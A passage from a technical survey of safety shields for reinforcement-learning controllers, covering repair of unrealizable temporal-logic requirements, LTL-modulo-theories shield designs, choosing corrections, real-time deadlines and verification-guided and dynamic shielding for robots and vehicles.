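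Some shields make such repairs themselves. Georgescu (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an adaptive shield on a mine pump and on the Atari game Seaquest. The shield uses GR(1) requirements, a restricted form of LTL for which synthesis is comparatively fast. Learning agents with this shield kept a near-optimal reward and complied perfectly with the logical rules, while fixed controllers built from the rules often earned much less reward. Because compliance is measured against the repaired rules, somebody still has to judge whether a repair was acceptable.

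### Restricting the environment

Both explanations for the drone invite the designer to add an assumption. If turbulence never exceeds 0.4 along an axis, the drone can hold its position with 0.1 to spare. To rule out sudden reversals, the designer can write, for the wind *w* along one axis,

always (*w* > 0.3 → next (*w* ≥ −0.3))

and a matching rule for the other direction. Wind records can refute such assumptions but can't prove them, and the guarantee lapses with the first gust that breaks one.

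An assumption can also fail because of what the system does. Suppose a designer describes a vehicle's response to its two pedals, with the measured speed as an environment variable:

always (brake ≥ 3 → next (speed ≤ 5))
always (throttle ≥ 3 → next (speed > 5))

Each line looks reasonable, but no speed satisfies both if the system presses both pedals at once. The system can therefore press both pedals at the first step, after which it no longer has to meet any guarantee. A synthesis tool would report that the requirement is realizable even if the guarantee were impossible to meet. On the road, the vehicle will still have some speed when both pedals are pressed, and the shield will no longer protect it.

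*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on automatically built supervisors for robots, calls requirements of this kind *non-well-separated*. A designer can detect them by replacing all the guarantees with "false" and repeating the realizability check. If the requirement is still realizable, either the system can win merely by making the assumptions fail, or the assumptions contradict each other from the start.

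One solution is to place "never press both pedals" outside the formula "assumptions → guarantees", where it always applies. If it were one of the guarantees, it would lapse with the others. Another solution is to limit the second assumption to steps at which the brake is below 3.

### Changing the machine

Sometimes the requirement and the assumptions are both right, but the machine is too weak. To hold its position against a wind of 0.6, the drone needs an acceleration of 1.2 instead of 1, which a stronger motor would provide. Similarly, a stop action would keep the robot in the first section from being trapped between obstacles.

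This repair keeps the safety requirement and the assumptions about the environment unchanged, but it costs money, and the model has to match the new hardware. If the designer raises the limit to 1.2 in the model but the motor still delivers only 1, the tool will approve a shield whose corrections are too weak in winds that take more than 1 to counter. A policy trained with the old motor may also behave differently with the new one.

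### Keeping as much as possible

When no single repair is acceptable, the designer can keep some rules and drop others. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), which studies LTL over finite traces, defines a *realisable core* as a realizable set of rules that becomes unrealizable as soon as any other rule from the list joins it. The requirement with rules A to D has three such cores:

| Core | A winning strategy |
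|---|---|
| A and D | play the larger of 10 and *x* + 1 |
| B and C | play 0 |
| C and D | play 0 if *x* ≤ 15, and *x* + 1 otherwise |

The other three pairs are unrealizable, and any three of the rules include at least one of those pairs. The designer must therefore drop two rules, although each explanation in the earlier example seemed to require only one repair. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* chooses between cores by giving each rule a value and taking the core with the highest total.

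Testing every subset takes too long when there are many rules, since 20 rules have about a million subsets. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026), which also deals with finite traces, avoids this with a single pass over the game that computes which combinations of goals the system can guarantee from each state.

Adding up values is dangerous when some rules concern safety, because enough comfort rules could outweigh a rule against collisions. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2018) separates *hard* requirements, which the system must always meet, from *soft* ones, which it should meet as far as possible. Their method passes the problem to a MaxSAT solver, which must satisfy every hard condition and, within that limit, maximizes the total weight of the soft conditions it satisfies.

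A soft rule can be partly satisfied. *Reactive synthesis with maximum realizability of linear temporal logic specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2020) ranks the ways of falling short. If a system can't satisfy "always *p*", the next best result is that *p* holds permanently from some point on, and the third best is that *p* holds infinitely often. Neither limits how long a violation may last. That may be tolerable for a rule about smooth driving, but a rule against collisions has to be hard.

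For requirements with numbers, this work has only begun. César Sánchez presented a paper, "Maximum Realizability for LTL Modulo Theories", at the conference PROLE in 2026 (IMDEA Software, 2026). IMDEA Software, where much of the research on LTL modulo theories takes place, also announced a project on a related idea in *Internship in Best-Effort Synthesis Modulo Theories* (2026). *Best-effort synthesis* keeps all the rules and builds a strategy that wins whenever winning is still possible, given what the environment has done so far. Researchers have developed it for finite traces, and the project is to extend it to numbers.

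For the integer requirement, a best-effort system could set *y* = 1 when *x* is 2 and *y* = 2 otherwise. It would violate the requirement only if *x* went from below 2 to exactly 2. No later action can undo a violation of an "always" requirement, so best-effort synthesis then treats all further actions as equally good. The machine is still running, so the designer has to decide separately what it should do.

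## Building the shield and choosing its corrections

Once the designer has a realizable requirement, synthesis tools can build a shield from it. Rodríguez and colleagues (AAAI 2025) describe two shield designs with the same three parts. The *partitioner* takes the numeric input and finds the reaction it belongs to. A finite machine keeps track of earlier steps and determines which choices are permitted. The *provider*, an SMT solver, then finds numbers that produce a permitted choice. The shields reuse work from Rodríguez and Sánchez's *Adaptive Reactive Synthesis for LTL and LTLf Modulo Theories*, which used Boolean abstraction to build controllers with numeric inputs and outputs.

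The example from the section on finite games has an integer input *x* and an integer output *y*. If *x* is below 10, *y* must be above 9 at the next step. If *x* is at least 10, *y* must be at most *x* at the same step.

### Following one controller

The simpler design starts with an LTL tool, which solves the finite game and returns one controller that picks a single choice in every situation. In the example, it might always pick the choice with *y* above 9. The allowed values of *y* are then 10 and above when *x* is 7, and 10 to 15 when *x* is 15.

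The shield checks whether the proposed *y* gives every literal the same truth value as the controller's choice. If it does, the shield passes the proposal on. If not, the provider finds a *y* that does.

Rodríguez and colleagues point out that this design would be useless in ordinary LTL. Outputs in LTL are propositions, so a policy that had to match the controller at every step would have nothing left to decide. When outputs are numbers, the controller only determines which conditions hold, and the policy can still pick any values that satisfy them.

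The designer could also drop the policy and let the controller run the machine. Rodríguez and Sánchez rejected this option for their four-legged robot. They argue that no small finite model represents terrain, foot contact and sensor errors faithfully, so the controller would be too cautious, depend on a drastically simplified model, or be too large to compute. Aims such as speed and a short path are also hard to express in temporal logic.

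Under the correctness theorem for the controller-based shield, the policy and the shield together meet the requirement, whatever the policy proposes. The theorem holds because the executed output always produces the choice that the controller picked, whether the shield passes the proposal or replaces it, and because a winning strategy for the finite game also wins the numeric one, as argued in the section on finite games.

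This argument fails if the shield accepts every proposal that doesn't immediately violate a rule. In the third section, such a shield let a vehicle hold its speed until no action could prevent a crash. A winning controller never reaches such a state, so it has no move that helps there. A shield can only accept choices other than the controller's if it can identify the states from which the system can still win.

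### Admitting every winning move

The more flexible design uses the winning region, which contains this information. In the example, the region has two states, *free* and *owing*. The shield is in *free* at the start and after any *x* of at least 10. It is in *owing* after any *x* below 10, because *y* must then be above 9. The table shows the outputs the shield permits.

| State | If *x* is below 10 | If *x* is at least 10 |
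|---|---|---|
| *free* | any *y* | *y* at most *x* |
| *owing* | *y* above 9 | *y* above 9 and at most *x* |

The shield evaluates the literals on the proposed output. If the winning region contains a move with these truth values from the current state, the shield leaves the proposal unchanged. Otherwise it selects truth values that the region permits, and the provider turns them into a number. In both cases, the shield updates its state from the output that the machine executes. In some winning regions, the same truth values can lead to several states, and the shield then tracks all of them.

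The theorem for this shield covers safety requirements. Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted choice for every reaction, so the shield can always choose one and every run stays in the region. If a run violated the requirement, it would have a finite prefix after which no continuation could satisfy the requirement. The system can't win after such a prefix, so a run that stays in the winning region never has one.

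That last step doesn't work for liveness requirements. Suppose that after any *x* below 10, *y* must eventually exceed 9. The system can win from every state because it can always output 10 later. The winning region therefore permits another delay at every step, and the shield would never correct a policy that always proposes 0. A controller-based shield does enforce this requirement, because the controller picks a *y* above 9 at some point and the policy has to follow.

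### Five steps through both shields

Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate shielding with the inputs 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10 and the proposals 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The table shows how each shield handles these values, using the controller that always requires *y* above 9. When a shield corrects a proposal, it substitutes the nearest value it permits.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
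| Input *x* | 15 | 15 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Proposed *y* | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| State | *free* | *free* | *free* | *owing* | *owing* |
| Winning region permits | up to 15 | up to 15 | any *y* | 10 or more | only 10 |
| Output with winning region | 6 | 5 | 13 | 16 | **10** |
| Controller permits | 10 to 15 | 10 to 15 | 10 or more | 10 or more | only 10 |
| Output with controller | **10** | **10** | 13 | 16 | **10** |

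The winning-region shield changes only the last proposal. The input at step 3 was below 10, so *y* must now be above 9, and the current input limits it to 10. The controller-based shield makes the same correction but also replaces 6 and 5, although both are safe.

The number of needless overrides depends on which controller the LTL tool returns. Another winning controller might pick a *y* of at most 9 whenever *x* is at least 10 and the state is *free*, and a *y* above 9 otherwise. A shield based on it would accept 6 and 5 and change only the last proposal. But it would reject a proposal of 12 at step 0, even though 12 is also safe.

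Rodríguez and colleagues prove that a winning-region shield never changes an output that has passed through a controller-based shield. But a controller-based shield can change an output that has passed through a winning-region shield, as the proposal of 6 shows.

The theorem for the winning region also holds for any part of the region in which every state keeps at least one move for every reaction. The designer can therefore combine the moves of several controllers instead of computing the whole region. A shield that combined the two controllers above would accept both 6 and 12 at step 0.

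### Overrides caused by missing reactions

A winning-region shield can also override safe actions if the abstraction left out some reactions. Suppose the first input is *x* = 0 and the policy proposes *y* = 2, which no rule forbids. This proposal produces choice 4 from the earlier table (*x* < 10, *y* ≤ 9 and *y* > *x*). The full list contains the reaction {2, 3, 4} for this input, so the shield accepts the proposal.

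The shortened list has only the minimal reactions, {2, 3} and {5, 6, 7}. A shield built from it is still safe, but it treats *x* = 0 like *x* = 9, where choice 4 is impossible. At *x* = 0, it therefore replaces every proposal from 1 to 9, including 2, with a *y* that is at most 0 or at least 10. At *x* = −20, it replaces every proposal from −19 to 9.

The partitioner also needs a different test when the list is short. Under the original definition, *x* = 0 belongs to neither remaining reaction, so the partitioner must instead look for a reaction whose choices are all possible at *x* = 0. Rodríguez and colleagues write the shield's check as "if *x* belongs to this reaction, then *y* produces this choice". This statement is true for every *y* when *x* doesn't belong to the reaction. Combining the printed check with the short list would therefore produce a shield that accepts any output at *x*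 = 0, even *y* = 3 when the previous input was 7.

A solver can test whether a list is complete by searching for an input that doesn't belong to any reaction on it. For the short list, it would find *x* = 0 or another input below 9. Completing the list can take a lot of computation because the faster search algorithms skip the missing reactions.

The designer can sometimes avoid the needless overrides without listing every reaction. Leaving out reactions doesn't change which states are winning, for the same reason that it doesn't change the verdict. If the literals' truth values alone determine the next state, as in the example, a shield can accept any proposal that leads to a winning state. Such a shield would accept the proposal *y* = 2, because it leads to the winning state *owing*. The published design instead looks up the permitted choices by reaction, so its shield is fully permissive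 only if the list of reactions is complete.

### How much intervention to choose

A permissive shield overrides few safe actions. The most permissive version in Rodríguez and colleagues' framework combines the full list of reactions with the whole winning region, and both take longer to compute than their simpler alternatives. For liveness requirements, computing the region may never finish. A single controller is easier to read. It is also easier to find, because the designer can use mature methods such as *bounded synthesis*, which looks for a controller with at most a given number of states.

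Rodríguez and colleagues call the combination of minimal reactions and a single controller "maximally intrusive" and prove that it can always be computed. The name is a little misleading, because two controllers built from the same list can override different proposals.

They recommend a permissive shield if the policy's decisions should take priority, and an intrusive one if the requirement should, for example in especially critical tasks. But both kinds enforce the same safety requirement, so the intrusive shield's additional overrides don't strengthen the guarantee. The better reasons to accept them are that a small controller is easier to inspect and that the requirement may include liveness.

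A designer who wants to restrict the policy further can add rules, which at least make the restriction visible. Rodríguez and colleagues did this for a wheeled robot. On one recorded run of 288 steps, their shield changed 47 actions when it enforced only safety rules. Adding rules for predictable movement raised the number to 77, and adding rules for efficient movement as well raised it to 172.

More overrides don't necessarily mean better behaviour, because an added rule can be wrong. One of the rules for predictable movement is supposed to prevent sharp turns while the robot accelerates. As printed, it forbids any turn greater than 3 · speed², where positive turns are to the right. The robot therefore can't turn right at all at speed 0, but can turn right by up to 3 at speed 1. Because the rule allows sharper right turns at higher speeds, some of the additional overrides may have made the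 robot's behaviour worse.

### Choosing the replacement

When the shield rejects a proposal, it can usually choose from many legal replacements. Suppose the state is *free*, *x* is 15 and the policy proposes 16. Every integer up to 15 is legal, and a solver without further instructions may return 15 or −1000.

An optimizing solver can instead return the largest or smallest legal value, or optimize a weighted sum of several variables. Here the largest legal value is 15, but there is no smallest because the requirement sets no lower limit on *y*. A real motor has a lower limit, and the designer should include it in the requirement so that the provider never returns a command the motor can't execute.

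The legal value nearest to the proposal, in this case 15, is often the best replacement because the proposal reflects what the policy learned about the task. Over the integers, a nearest legal value exists whenever there is any legal value, because the distances are non-negative whole numbers and one of them must be the smallest.

Linear optimization can minimize the distance |*y*′ − *y*| between the replacement *y*′ and the proposal *y* if the designer adds a variable *d*, requires *d* ≥ *y*′ − *y* and *d* ≥ *y* − *y*′, and minimizes *d*. Rodríguez and colleagues write that linear optimization can't minimize this distance because the absolute value isn't linear, but this standard method avoids that problem.

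They use *soft constraints* instead, which are conditions that the solver satisfies only if it can. Their soft constraint says that for every legal value *z*, the replacement is closer to the proposal than *z* is:

∀*z* (*z* is legal → |*y*′ − *y*| < |*z* − *y*|)

In this form the constraint can never hold, because *z* can be *y*′ itself, and no value is closer than itself. The solver would ignore the soft constraint and return any legal value, without reporting an error. The accompanying lemma correctly uses ≤ instead of <.

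If the winning region permits several choices, the shield has to compare the nearest value from each. Suppose the designer adds a rule that the first *y* must be at most 9, and the policy proposes 11 at *x* = 0. Choice 3 requires *y* to be at most 0, so its nearest value is 0. Choice 4 permits 1 to 9, so its nearest value is 9, and the shield outputs 9. The short list of reactions lacks choice 4, so a shield built from it has to output 0. Missing reactions can therefore make necessary corrections larger and also cause unnecessary ones.

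### What "nearest" means

When a controller has several outputs, the nearest replacement depends on their units. Suppose a robot proposes to drive at 1 m/s while turning right by 30 degrees, and it can avoid an obstacle either by slowing to 0.5 m/s or by not turning. If the shield adds up the changes in metres per second and degrees, slowing down counts as 0.5 and cancelling the turn counts as 30, so the shield slows the robot. If it measures speed in centimetres per second, slowing down counts as 50, so it cancels the turn instead. The designer has to decide how much a change in speed matters compared with a change in direction.

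A poor choice of distance is easy to overlook when actions are encoded as bitvectors. In the four-legged robot's 17-bit action, bits 10 to 13 hold the speed, and the bits below them hold the gait and two foot-contact patterns. Suppose the speed must fall from 5 to 3, and the shield chooses the nearest legal action by treating all 17 bits as one number. The nearest number with speed 3 has a 1 in each of the ten lower bits, so the correction would usually change the gait and the foot-contact patterns too. Measuring the change in each field separately avoids this.

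Making the smallest change at each step may also make the total change larger than necessary. Suppose a motor has settings from 0 to 15. It must never run at 5 to 9, where it vibrates, and it must be off at the step after any setting above 9. The policy proposes 8 and then 4. The nearest legal setting to 8 is 10, a change of 2. The motor must then be off, so the shield changes 4 to 0, and the total change is 6. If the shield had replaced 8 with 4, it could have accepted the second proposal, and the total change would have been 4. But the shield must choose each correction before the policy makes its next proposal, so it can't in general find the smallest total.

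### When no nearest value exists

Over the reals, a nearest legal value may not exist. Suppose *y* must be strictly above 9 and the policy proposes 8. For any legal value, the point halfway between it and 9 is also legal and is closer to 8.

Rodríguez and colleagues therefore allow any positive tolerance *ε*. They prove that there is always a legal value whose distance is within *ε* of the best possible. With *ε* = 0.01, the solver may return any value above 9 and up to 9.01.

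Such a value satisfies the requirement but may be very close to the limit. If the solver returns 9.004 and the motor rounds commands to one decimal place, it executes 9.0, which violates the requirement.

A closed bound, which includes its end point, solves both problems. If the designer replaces *y* > 9 with *y* ≥ 9.1, the nearest legal value to 8 is 9.1, which the motor can execute exactly. But the new rule is stricter, so the designer has to check realizability again. In the example, an input below 10 can be followed by *x* = 10, where *y* must be at most 10. Any bound up to 10 therefore keeps the requirement realizable, but a bound of 10.1 makes it unrealizable.

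Open bounds can appear even if the designer wrote only ≤ and ≥, because a choice may require a literal to be false, and the negation of *y* ≤ *x* is *y* > *x*. Suppose a controller picks choice 4 at *x* = 0, so that *y* must be above 0 and at most 9. If the policy proposes −1, no value allowed by this choice is nearest to it. The winning-region shield doesn't have this problem when the state is *free*, because it permits values on both sides of 0 and accepts −1 unchanged.

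### Weighing preferences

Besides safety and nearness, the designer may have other preferences, such as low settings to save energy. Soft constraints can express these preferences without endangering safety, because the solver must satisfy all the hard constraints first. But they need a solver that runs while the machine is operating, since the functions that compute corrections in advance don't support them.

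When preferences conflict, the designer has to give them weights. Suppose *x* is 0, the first *y* must be at most 9, and the policy proposes 11. The nearest legal value is 9, but the designer prefers a *y* of at most 5. If "nearest" and "at most 5" are both soft constraints and "at most 5" has the higher weight, the solver satisfies "at most 5" and violates "nearest", because no value satisfies both. All values up to 5 then have the same score, so the solver may return a value as far from 11 as −1000.

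A better approach is to use a cost that grows with every unit of distance from the proposal. If each unit costs 1 and exceeding 5 costs *w*, then *y* = 9 costs 2 + *w* and *y* = 5 costs 6. The shield picks 5 if *w* is greater than 4 and 9 if *w* is less than 4. Values below 5 always cost more than 5, so the shield never moves further from the proposal than the preference requires.

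## Meeting the control deadline

A controller that runs at 50 Hz sends the motors a command every 20 ms. Within that time, the machine has to read its sensors and run both the neural network and the shield. A vehicle at 10 m/s covers 20 cm in 20 ms, so a correction that arrives one step late takes effect 20 cm past the position it was calculated for. The correctness theorems assume that the system responds to each input before the next one arrives, so they don't cover late corrections.

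The shields in the previous section call an SMT solver to find a replacement command, and a general solver call has no fixed time limit. The designer can stop the solver after, for example, 10 ms, but the shield then needs another way to get a legal command. Repeating the last command may break the requirement. In the earlier integer example, an output of 13 is legal when *x* is 15 but illegal if *x* then falls to 10.

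A low average time is therefore not enough, because a shield that usually takes 0.2 ms but takes 50 ms once an hour misses a deadline every hour.

The designer can do the Boolean abstraction and solve the finite game before deployment, because both depend only on the requirement. These computations can therefore run for hours on a large computer. In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, they took more than two and a half hours for the train requirement. Only the partitioner, the finite machine and the provider from the previous section have to run at each step. The finite machine only follows a stored table, which took 2.5 microseconds (µs) on average in a small example. The partitioner and the provider have to evaluate formulas about numbers, and using a solver for this can cause delays.

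### Ruling out impossible corrections in advance

An earlier shield for real-valued signals also faced this problem. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car engine, where *μ* is the relative error in the air-fuel ratio. In power mode, |*μ*| must stay below 0.2. After the engine returns to normal mode, |*μ*| must stay below 0.02 until the next switch to power mode.

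A shield for true-or-false propositions treats |*μ*| < 0.2 and |*μ*| < 0.02 as unrelated. Suppose both are false in normal mode. The rule for normal mode mentions only |*μ*| < 0.02, so a shield that changes as little as possible makes that one true and leaves the other false. The engine can't carry out this correction because no number is both at least 0.2 and below 0.02.

The shield could block this combination during operation and look for another. But the next combination may be impossible too, and Wu and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict how many rounds the search will need. They therefore check the combinations at design time and add two restrictions to the game. One removes corrections that no real numbers can produce, and the other removes controller errors that can't occur, so the shield doesn't have to handle them. The list of reactions in Boolean abstraction has a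 similar purpose.

During operation, the shield solves only one set of linear constraints, using a linear programming solver. In power mode, this solver may return any value between −0.2 and 0.2, so the corrected signal could jump from −0.19 to 0 between steps. Wu and colleagues add a criterion that favours smooth signals.

The shield also avoids many solver calls by first predicting the next value from recent ones with linear regression. If the prediction satisfies the constraints, the shield outputs it, and otherwise it calls the solver. This lowers the average time but not the longest time, because after a failed prediction the shield still has to wait for the solver.

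### A comparison on 13 requirements

Rodríguez and colleagues compared their shield for LTL modulo theories with this earlier one on the 13 requirements that Wu and colleagues used. Their shield took 157 µs on average to produce the numeric output, and the earlier one took 557 µs. Across the individual requirements, their shield was 2.4 to 5.4 times as fast. Its Boolean step was about 2.2 times as fast, even though that step both detects and corrects errors and the earlier shield's time covers only detection.

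It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the methods, because the published comparison does not name the computer used for either one. Of the 13 output times for the earlier shield, 12 are exact multiples of 10 µs, unlike those for the newer shield. The earlier shield's times may therefore have been taken from an older publication. If so, part of the gap could come from running the newer shield on a faster computer.

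At 50 Hz, the difference in speed matters little, because even 557 µs is less than 3% of a 20 ms step, although a small processor on board a robot may take much longer. The newer shield has a clearer advantage in the range of requirements it handles. The earlier shield handles only linear arithmetic over the reals, while the newer one also handles integers. It took 157 µs on average when Rodríguez and colleagues interpreted the same requirements over the integers, and 171 µs when the shield had to return the legal value nearest to the policy's proposal.

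These are all averages over calls to a solver, so they don't limit how long a single call may take.

### Replacing the solver with stored functions

The provider solves almost the same problem again and again, with only the input changed. In their 2024 work on controllers, Rodríguez and colleagues solve it once for all inputs, before deployment. For a reaction *R* and one of its choices *C*, they look for a function *h* that satisfies

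∀*x* (*R*(*x*) → *C*(*x*, *h*(*x*)))

This is a Skolem function, like those that described the environment's winning moves in the section on realizability, but here it computes the system's output. The section on finite games listed several for the integer example. When *x* is at least 10, *h*(*x*) = *x* + 1 produces the choice in which *y* is above *x*, so the provider only has to add 1 instead of calling a solver.

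A tool called AEval finds these functions automatically, and Rodríguez and colleagues translate them into C++ and compile them. Each function is a fixed list of comparisons and arithmetic operations, so an engineer can work out the longest it could take to run on a given processor.

A function can also take the policy's proposal as a second input and return the nearest value that produces the choice. Suppose the choice requires *y* to be above 9 and at most *x*, and call the proposal *z*. For any integer *x* of at least 10, the function is

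*h*(*x*, *z*) = 10 if *z* < 10, *x* if *z* > *x*, and *z* otherwise

At *x* = 15, the function turns a proposal of 6 into 10, turns 20 into 15 and leaves 12 unchanged. If its second input is the previous output instead of the proposal, the same function keeps the signal as smooth as the choice allows. Wu and colleagues' extra criterion had the same aim. The designer can store several functions for the same choice and switch between them during operation without solving the game again.

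A preference can be built into a stored function only if, for every input, some output satisfies both the preference and the requirement. If *y* must exceed *x* and the designer prefers *y* below 100, no output satisfies both when *x* is 200. A solver with soft constraints would then drop the preference. For a stored function, the designer has to write the exception into the preference, for example "*y* is below 100 if *x* is at most 98".

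Rodríguez and colleagues measured the speedup on a laptop with an M1 processor. In a small example, the provider took 169 µs on average with a solver and 2.9 µs with stored functions. On larger requirements, including the train, the functions were 50 to 60 times as fast as the solver.

The functions also gave repeatable outputs. In one test, the same five inputs repeated 100 times, and several outputs were legal in 400 of the 500 steps. In these steps, the solver usually returned 2, but it returned 3, 4 or 5 in 20 of them. The stored functions returned 2 every time. All the outputs were legal, so the variation didn't affect safety. But an engineer investigating a fault may be unable to reproduce it if the shield responds differently to the same readings.

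### What still takes too long

In the small example, the partitioner was slower than the provider, taking 28 ms on average, which already exceeds a 20 ms step. Replacing the solver in the provider therefore cut the total time per step by only about 0.6%. The benchmark results leave out the partitioner's time because it is the same with both kinds of provider, so a 50-fold speedup in the provider doesn't show that the complete controller meets a deadline.

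The partitioner was slow because it tested the formula for each reaction in turn. These formulas contain quantifiers ("there exists" and "for all"), which are slow to evaluate. Rodríguez and colleagues say this step is easy to optimize. In linear arithmetic, for instance, the designer can remove the quantifiers before deployment. The three reaction formulas in the integer example then become *x* ≤ 8, *x* = 9 and *x* ≥ 10, and the partitioner needs at most two comparisons.

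In their experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues also built each function when the controller first needed it. They call the build time of around 2 seconds negligible, but a controller running at 50 Hz takes 100 steps in that time. A machine with a deadline needs all its functions built before it starts, including those for combinations of reaction and choice that may never occur.

AEval accepts only linear arithmetic, so a requirement with the exact stopping distance *v*²/(2*b*) would need another tool or a safe linear approximation.

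A designer who needs soft constraints can combine both methods. The shield first computes a legal output with a stored function, then runs the solver in the remaining time to find a better one. If the solver finishes before the deadline, the shield sends the solver's output. Otherwise, it sends the stored function's output. The deadline then affects only how well the output suits the designer's preferences, as long as the partitioner is also fast enough.

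### Running the shield only where the policy may be unsafe

Most of a shield's checks confirm that the proposed action was safe. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use a network verifier to identify in advance which checks are unnecessary. The verifier takes a region of inputs and a rule, and searches the region for an input that makes the network's output break the rule. If it proves that no such input exists, the policy doesn't need a shield there.

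Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks and selected the five best for each. In the simpler task, Particle World, an agent moves up, down, left or right through a two-dimensional arena with obstacles. It must never take a step longer than the free distance in the direction it moves. The five policies had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. Verification alone would have rejected all five without providing a safe alternative.

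A full shield prevented collisions, but a run then took 31 to 40 times as much computing time as with the policy alone. The shield changed only 5 to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues reduce the number of checks in five steps:

1. A sampling tool divides the input space into regions and tests random points in each. If it finds no unsafe point in a region, it labels the region as probably safe. Otherwise it splits the region further or labels it unsafe.
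2. The verifier Marabou checks every region that the sampling tool labelled as probably safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region joins the unsafe ones.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 on average in Particle World. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which leads to unnecessary checks but not to unsafe actions.
4. A solver can simplify the description of the unsafe regions into a shorter formula.
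5. During operation, the machine checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and runs the shield only if it does.

Corsi and colleagues left the fourth step out of their timing tests because checking the formula was slightly slower than checking the list of regions. For Particle World, the verifier took about two hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors. Sampling took four to eight minutes, and synthesizing the shield took less than three seconds.

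The table shows the range over the five policies for each task. In Mapless Navigation, the second task, a robot uses lidar readings to find its way through an unknown area. Computing times are multiples of the time without a shield.

| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in which the guided shield ran | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Computing time, shield always on | 31–40 | 4.4–4.8 |
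| Computing time, guided shield | 13–22 | 1.5–3.6 |
| Time saved | 41–65% | 21–71% |

The Mapless Navigation results have a weaker guarantee because Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier to save time. The policy therefore ran unshielded in regions that were only probably safe.

The savings also depend on how long the shield takes to run. One Mapless Navigation policy used the shield in only 1.3% of steps, which should have added about 5% to the computing time, but its runs took 60% longer than without a shield. Most of the difference probably comes from checking the regions. Each shield in these tests contained 1,000 formulas. A smaller shield would save proportionally less because the region check would take just as long, although Corsi and colleagues write that the number of formulas doesn't affect the relative saving.

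The method doesn't help a machine meet a strict deadline. When an input lies in an unsafe region, the machine has to check the regions and then run the whole shield, so its slowest step becomes slightly slower. The method is useful if the machine needs to save energy or share its processor with other tasks.

The rule in Particle World concerns a single step, so the verifier needs only the network's input and output. When a rule spans several steps, the same output may be legal at some times and not others. In the integer example, an output of 5 at *x* = 7 is legal in the state *free* but not in *owing*. The verifier would have to check each state separately, and the finite machine would have to keep tracking the state while the rest of the shield was switched off.

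Retraining the policy invalidates the safe regions, as it does any proof about a network. The designer has to repeat the sampling, verification and clustering, which would take about another two hours for Particle World. Until the new regions are ready, the same shield can run at every step. Like other forms of verification, the method also needs access to the network's weights.

### When the requirement changes during operation

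So far the requirement has been fixed before the machine starts. If only a number in it can change, the designer can treat that number as an input. For the four-legged robot, the fixed speed limit of 3 on slippery ground becomes an environment variable *L*:

always (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ *L*)

One shield then covers all values of *L*. The realizability check must allow for every possible change of *L*, so the designer must also state that *L* is never negative, because no speed would be legal if it were.

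Meeting the control deadline is harder when the requirement depends on a map the robot is still discovering, because every new obstacle adds a set of positions to avoid. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) study a robot that sees obstacles only within a square around itself. They divide the robot's possible positions and headings into a grid. On their coarsest grid, the square has 20 × 20 = 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield in advance for every arrangement would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields, a number with 121 digits. Building a new shield whenever the view changes avoids this, but takes time during operation.

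Before deployment, their method computes for each cell a shield that keeps the robot out of that cell. During operation, it selects the shields for the cells that contain obstacles and keeps only the actions that all of those shields allow.

Applying a separate shield for each obstacle may leave the robot without a legal action. Suppose a robot that can't stop or turn back is approaching a fork with an obstacle in each branch. Each shield accounts for only one obstacle, so it allows the robot to enter the fork and take the other branch. At the fork, no action satisfies both shields. The method therefore works backwards from such states, like the algorithm for the winning region, and removes the actions that lead to them.

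The resulting shield allows exactly the same actions as one built from scratch on the same grid. Building it this way is faster because the shields for single cells have already excluded many actions, so there are fewer left to check.

Corsi and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle with three grids. Preparation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. Combining the shields then took from a fraction of a second to several seconds per step on a personal computer. Rebuilding the shield took up to five times as long as combining, and the differences were largest on the finest grid.

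The method is still too slow for the vehicle in the test, which chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. A 3-second update would span 30 of these steps, or 150 steps for a controller running at 50 Hz. Unlike a simulation, a moving vehicle can't pause until the update is finished.

The way the method treats unseen areas suggests a way to handle late updates. Each new shield has to start from a state in which it still has a safe action, even if the robot has just discovered an obstacle. Corsi and colleagues ensure this by fencing off everything beyond the visible square as if it were an obstacle. Each shield can therefore keep the robot safe within the area it has already seen. If the obstacles don't move and the robot keeps track of its position in that area, it could follow the old shield until the new one is ready. Having to stay in the old area would slow the robot down but wouldn't put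 it at risk. Moving obstacles could enter that area before the update is finished, and Corsi and colleagues leave them to future work.

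## Choosing another kind of shield for continuous motion

LTL modulo theories handles rules about sequences of steps, but the designer still has to work out much of the motion. For the braking vehicle, the designer had to supply the literal *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*), which took a few lines of algebra. A drone with ten state variables rarely has such a simple formula. Four other kinds of shield start from the motion.

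The braking vehicle is a good test for all four because the right answer is known. The vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and is 12 m from an obstacle. Each time step lasts half a second, and the brakes can slow the vehicle at up to 5 m/s². To stay safe, it must brake at 2.85 m/s² or more during the next step.

### Dividing the states into cells

A *grid shield* divides the range of each state variable into intervals, so that every state lies in one rectangular cell. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) build such shields in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* for systems that combine smooth motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball. For each cell *C* and action, they find every cell *C*′ that the system can reach one step later from at least one state in *C*.

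They then solve a game on the cells, using the backward algorithm from the first section to remove every cell from which the environment can force a violation. During operation, the shield looks up the current cell and permits the actions that lead only to remaining cells.

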